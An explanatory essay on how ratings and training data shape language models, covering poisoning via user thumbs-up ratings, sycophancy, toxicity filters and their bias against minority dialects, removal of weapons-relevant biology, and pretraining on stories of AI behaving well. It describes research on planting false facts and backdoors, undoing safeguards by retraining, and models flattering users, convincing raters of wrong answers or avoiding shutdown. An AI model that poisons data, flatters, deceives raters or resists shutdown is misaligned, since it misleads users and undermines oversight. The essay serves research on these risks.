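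In the main test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and the rest from an ordinary public dataset. The attacker tried to teach the model a made-up fact about an imaginary animal. A model with 7 billion weights picked the false statement in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in up to 65% afterwards. Its general ability hardly changed, so a routine check would have found nothing wrong. As in the experiments with poisoned documents, the number of dishonest ratings mattered more than their share.

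When the model had to answer in its own words, the invented fact mostly did not appear. It appeared in 16% of answers only after the researchers raised the attacker's share to half of 10,000 examples, which no single user of a large service could plausibly supply. An insecure coding habit was a worrying exception, appearing in 60% of free answers with the original amount of attacker data. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a fact that contradicts what it has already learned.

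Companies might also limit how much one account contributes or discard odd conversations, and the study couldn't test such safeguards. It shows that a thumbs-up can change what a model states as fact as well as its tone, but not that one person has ever done this to a commercial chatbot.

### Replacing raw approval

Ratings have also done a lot of good. Hillel and colleagues, summarising earlier research, credit training on preferences with making models more helpful and less toxic. After Meta retrained BlenderBot 3 with the help of a reward model, judges rated more of its replies as good. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI described users' clicks as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Conversations can't be scored exactly, as games of Go can, so training has to rely on people's judgments at some point.

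The stronger defence of ratings is that they needn't come from users. According to OpenAI's post, the factors in its rewards include correctness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules and whether users like the answer. The primary reward signal had kept GPT-4o's flattery down until the update weakened that signal's influence. On this account, the lesson of April 2025 is to take care over how much weight users' approval gets, which needn't be zero.

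Companies can pay trained raters, who have no stake in the conversation and so have less reason to enjoy hearing that the user was right. Williams and colleagues point out that a model also usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor the answer to one gullible person and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback did learn such tricks, becoming better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

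Written principles are a second substitute. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model judges answers against a list of written rules. Shapira and colleagues see their own results as support for such methods, since the bias they studied lies in people's preferences and not in the mathematics of the reward model. Fatigue and the wish to be liked can affect a person's judgment, but they don't change a rule such as "correct the user's factual mistakes". However, the model that applies the rule can make mistakes, and the model being trained will learn to exploit them, which is why DeepSeek limited its use of reward models. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, the filter that used written principles was only partly successful.

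Shapira and colleagues also propose a narrower fix that keeps the ratings but subtracts a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the two-answer example, a penalty of 0.405 would cancel the reward gap and leave the model flattering the user half the time, as it did before training. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops the increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. They didn't test the penalty on a working model, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

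Developers can apply the penalty only if they know when the user is wrong. For trivia and arithmetic, they can train on questions that have an answer key. The people in the study by Cheng and colleagues asked about quarrels with friends and relatives, which have no answer key, and they gave the chatbot only one side of the story.

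## Tests of filtering and selecting human input

If unselected text and ratings cause trouble, selecting them should help. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) shows why developers of language models took this idea seriously. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had five models continue the first halves. An automated service, Perspective API, rated the continuations for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion. For 48% of the harmless openings, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. If every attempt carried the same risk, that would be about 2.6% per attempt.

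The toxic output likely came from the training text. Gehman and colleagues rated GPT-2's training pages and found 4.3% toxic. OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities, but at least 63,000 of the pages had also appeared in communities that Reddit has banned or restricted.

The team then tried to lower the 48% rate. Blocking a list of swear words and slurs from GPT-2's output only reduced it to 43%. Training the model further on non-toxic web text reduced it to 23%, and training it on toxic text raised it to 77%. Choosing the training text therefore made a large difference but didn't eliminate toxic output. GPT-2 had none of the later training that chatbots now get, so these rates don't describe current products.

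### Where selection can act

Developers can choose their sources, as IBM did when it tested each addition to Watson's documents. They can also score individual documents with a list of forbidden words or a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to separate harmful text from harmless. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) cites Gopher, a language model whose makers filtered its data with Google SafeSearch, which mainly catches pornography. When the input comes from users, developers can trust some users more than others. They can also check what a system is about to output, as Watson's swear filter did. Checking output needs no retraining, but it doesn't change what the system has learned.

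Filtering with word lists takes little computation but is crude. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) points out that word lists miss hateful pages that contain no listed word and remove academic pages that quote one. A classifier can consider more context, but it also makes mistakes, and when harmful texts are rare, most of the texts it removes may be harmless.

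### Why filters remove so much harmless text

Suppose one document in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful documents but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. In a million documents, it removes 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless ones, or about 21 harmless documents for every harmful one.

The share of removed documents that are really harmful is called precision:

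$$\text{precision}=\frac{sr}{sr+(1-s)f}$$

where *s* is the harmful share of the data, *r* is the share of harmful documents the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless documents it wrongly flags. In the example, precision is 4.5%. If 10% of the documents were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 84%. A filter's accuracy in a test with plenty of harmful examples can therefore be a very poor guide to its accuracy on the web.

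The 50 harmful documents that get through could still matter, since as few as 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor.

### Telling helpers from trolls

A troll usually misbehaves more than once, so a filter can do better by looking at everything a user has sent. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta tested this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They trained a program to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using real messages labelled by simulated users. Half of these users were helpers who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of the labels were wrong.

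To find the trolls, the researchers split the data into parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other parts and compared its predictions with the users' labels. If a user disagreed with the predictions too often, the researchers discarded all of that user's data. For everyone else, they discarded only the labels that disagreed.

This can work even though the checking model has learned from bad labels. If the model is wrong 30% of the time, it will disagree with about 3 of a helper's 10 labels and about 6 of a troll's 10. Six disagreements out of ten are good grounds for suspicion, though a single one proves little.

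With helpers alone, the final program's error rate was 4%. Adding the trolls raised it to 31%. Discarding suspicious labels one at a time brought it down to 19%, and discarding suspicious users as well brought it down to 12%. Even a perfect filter would have reached only 8%, because removing bad data also leaves less to learn from. The best method removed 19 of the 23 percentage points of error that a perfect filter would have removed.

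It did so despite many mistakes. It caught 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of the examples it discarded were bad. When there were no trolls, using it raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

The filtering method that had worked best elsewhere failed against one kind of troll, who sent only unsafe messages, worded to be hard to recognise, and labelled them all safe. The error rate was 28% with this method and 21% without filtering. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because there were no correctly labelled messages of this kind to learn from.

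They also tried a gentler method, which scores each message by

$$\text{score}=\alpha f+(1-\alpha)g$$

where *f* is how trustworthy the message looks, *g* is the average for the same user's other messages, and α sets the balance between them. With α at 0.5, a doubtful message with *f* = 0.6 scores 0.75 if the user's other messages average 0.9, but 0.4 if they average 0.2. On 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3, this picked out bad messages better than judging each one alone.

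That agreement with real data is encouraging, but the main experiment used only about 200 messages, ten per user. A troll who opens a new account for every few messages would leave the filter with little history to use.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

The best evidence for filtering comes from tests on dangerous knowledge rather than abuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary web text and some on text without documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their strict filter removed any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms. A milder version sent those documents to a classifier for a second check. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

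The strict word-list filter removed mostly harmless documents. In a test where 36% of the documents were unwanted, it caught 98% of them, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. On web text, where unwanted documents are much rarer, it removed 8.42% of all documents. The classifier rated only 0.94% of the web documents as more likely than not to be unwanted. By that standard, roughly nine in ten of the removed documents were harmless.

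Filtering barely lowered the model's average score on general tests, from 56.1% to 55.5%. On biology questions where the model had to pick the most likely of four answers without seeing them listed together, the score fell from 36% to 24%, about what guessing would give. On a multiple-choice version, it fell from 43% to 35%, so the model kept some knowledge or some skill at guessing.

Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, and a few hundred steps of retraining are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid a rival safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models, presumably because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

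O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can train for that long can probably train for longer. They expect the bigger obstacle to be finding enough expert text.

Filtering kept the removed facts out of the models' weights, but the models could still use those facts when they appeared in the context. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each with the summary of a biology paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models answered well. A filtered chatbot with a search tool could therefore look up much of what its developers had removed.

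Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal handling of harmful text, did resist these questions. But no model, even one with both protections, withstood an attacker who retrained it and supplied the text.

### When toxic text helps

The case against filtering out abuse is stronger than it first appears. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion weights on the same filtered web text, adding posts from 4chan that made up between 0% and 25% of the training data. The posts came from /pol/, the board whose users had baited Tay.

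The models became more toxic, as expected from the frequency argument, but their toxicity also became easier to remove. The table compares training on clean data with training on a mix containing 10% 4chan data. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. Loss is the usual next-word loss on ordinary web text, so a higher loss means more damage to the model's general ability.

| Step taken after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Loss, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
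|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Steering means finding a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxic text, then pushing the activity in the opposite direction while the model generates text. After steering, the model trained on 4chan data had about the same loss as the one trained without it (2.85 against 2.88) but was less than half as toxic.

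Li and colleagues explain this by how cleanly a model represents toxicity. A model has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions, so some directions overlap. They measure a concept's overlap as

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each *v* is the direction for one concept, with length 1. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with, say, medical language, pushing 10 units away from toxicity also moves the model 8 units along the medical direction. With an overlap of 0.3, it moves only 3. In a toy network, concepts that rarely appeared in the training data overlapped more with others. In the larger models, simple classifiers reading the internal activity recognised toxic text more accurately when the training data had included 4chan.

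This is a serious result because the experiment held the amount of clean text constant and the benefit appeared with several methods. But without any of those later steps, adding 4chan made the model worse, and beyond 10% the benefit from steering began to shrink. The models were small, and the toxicity scores came from the same kind of automated rating that Gehman and colleagues used. Adding a measured amount of known abuse is also a form of selection, so the result is evidence against removing all bad text more than it is evidence against curation.

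O'Brien and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two findings. Precise facts about viruses appear in few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on those documents can't easily work the facts out. Being rude takes no special knowledge, so a model can still be rude after rude documents are removed from its training data, and it may be less able to recognise what to avoid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

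Results from image generators give this explanation some support. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that the generators still made unsafe pictures after training on data that contained none, and that further training on only safe pictures made them produce unsafe ones more often.

### Whose writing disappears

The harm from wrongly removing 19,980 documents depends on how they are distributed. If they are spread evenly, as the worked example assumed, losing 2% of the harmless text would hardly matter. But suppose 10,000 of the million documents are in a minority dialect, and 3,000 of those are among the wrongly removed. That dialect loses 30% of its text while the rest of the collection loses under 2%, and the filter's overall error rate is the same in both cases.

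Real filters wrongly remove some kinds of writing more than others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that C4's blocklist began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, and that it includes "sex". C4's makers removed every page that contained a listed word, so medical advice that mentioned sex would be removed along with pornography. Later studies cite the same research as showing that the list disproportionately removed African American English, and *Toxicity of the Commons* reports that blocking pornography also removes writing by or about LGBTQ+ people.

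Classifiers can have the same fault. Gehman and colleagues cite research in which toxicity detectors overestimated the toxicity of sentences such as "I'm a gay man". If abusive examples in the training data often mention a group, the classifier can learn to treat any mention of that group as a sign of abuse.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that several ways of making a model less toxic raised its perplexity, disproportionately for African American English and for text containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The models became worse at understanding and continuing such text, even when it was polite. The problem persists in newer datasets. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American English was often underrepresented and misrepresented in open training collections.

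Filtering can also weaken a model's ability to recognise abuse. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, summarises experiments by Longpre and colleagues in which toxicity filtering made models less likely to write abuse but also worse at identifying it. Li and colleagues found that detection improved steadily as they added more 4chan text to the training data. A company that wants its model to moderate a forum therefore has a good reason to include some insults in its training data.

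### Adding good examples

Developers can add good examples instead of removing bad ones. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Alignment Pretraining*, a study of what models learn from text about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on people. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights each and gave every model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them harmful but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model picked the harmful action.

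| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the added stories | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more, and doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. The filter removed 9.3% of the documents, while the good examples added only about 1% to the text. The added stories often showed an AI considering a harmful action and explaining why it chose otherwise, and removing bad stories can't teach a model that reasoning.

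The advantage persisted after later training. All four models went through the same fine-tuning and training on preferred answers. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good stories in its training data picked the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Training on the good stories lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

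These numbers probably overstate the practical benefit. For each situation in the first column, the researchers had generated about 2,800 stories in which an AI faced something similar and chose well, so the model had trained on material very close to the test. The second column guards against this, but its questions have the same format and come from similar material. Random guessing would score 50%, so scores of 45% and 51% show little leaning either way. Tice and colleagues warn that choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting well over a long task. Their method also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on insecure code.

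O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous knowledge out of the training data and mixed in false biology, hoping to confuse the model about the removed facts. This did no better than filtering alone and often raised the model's score on questions about the dangerous knowledge, perhaps because any biology text helped it guess.

The best time to add good examples is unclear. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them in the last 1% of pretraining, which would let a company improve a model it has already built. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) instead found advantages in starting at the beginning or a fifth of the way through.

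Developers can also rewrite a harmful text instead of removing it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to rewrite such a text as a conversation in which a parent conveys the original ideas to a middle-school child and explains why they are sensitive. This could teach a model what abuse is without giving it abuse to imitate, though the rewriting model then determines how every difficult subject is explained.

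### Who decides what is fit to learn from

Gehman and colleagues asked who decides whose writing a language model learns from. Reddit users partly decided this for one widely used copy of GPT-2's training data, because its makers included only pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. Those users were disproportionately male, and presumably few of them thought they were choosing text to train an AI.

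Language models now make many of these choices. In *Deep Ignorance*, Meta's Llama picked the forbidden terms, and in *Alignment Pretraining*, Anthropic's Claude wrote the questions that defined good behaviour. People chose the models and wrote their instructions, but nobody could have checked all 15 million stories that Tice and colleagues generated for *Alignment Pretraining*.

To filter by user, Ju and colleagues judged users by how often their labels disagreed with a model trained on everybody's labels. The helpers in their experiment always labeled correctly, so disagreement meant trolling. But in practice, people sincerely disagree about what is offensive, and this method could mistake somebody from a small group that finds a common joke insulting for a troll.

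Outsiders seldom have enough information to spot such mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results. The filtering section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, sexual content and personal data, including data "undesirable on integrity grounds", but it also gives no amounts or error rates.

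Developers have some reason for secrecy, since attackers could use a published list of forbidden words to learn which words to avoid, and publishing the removed documents could be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they removed for that reason. They still published their method, the share of text it removed and how often it was wrong, which is most of what an outsider would need to find out whose writing was removed.
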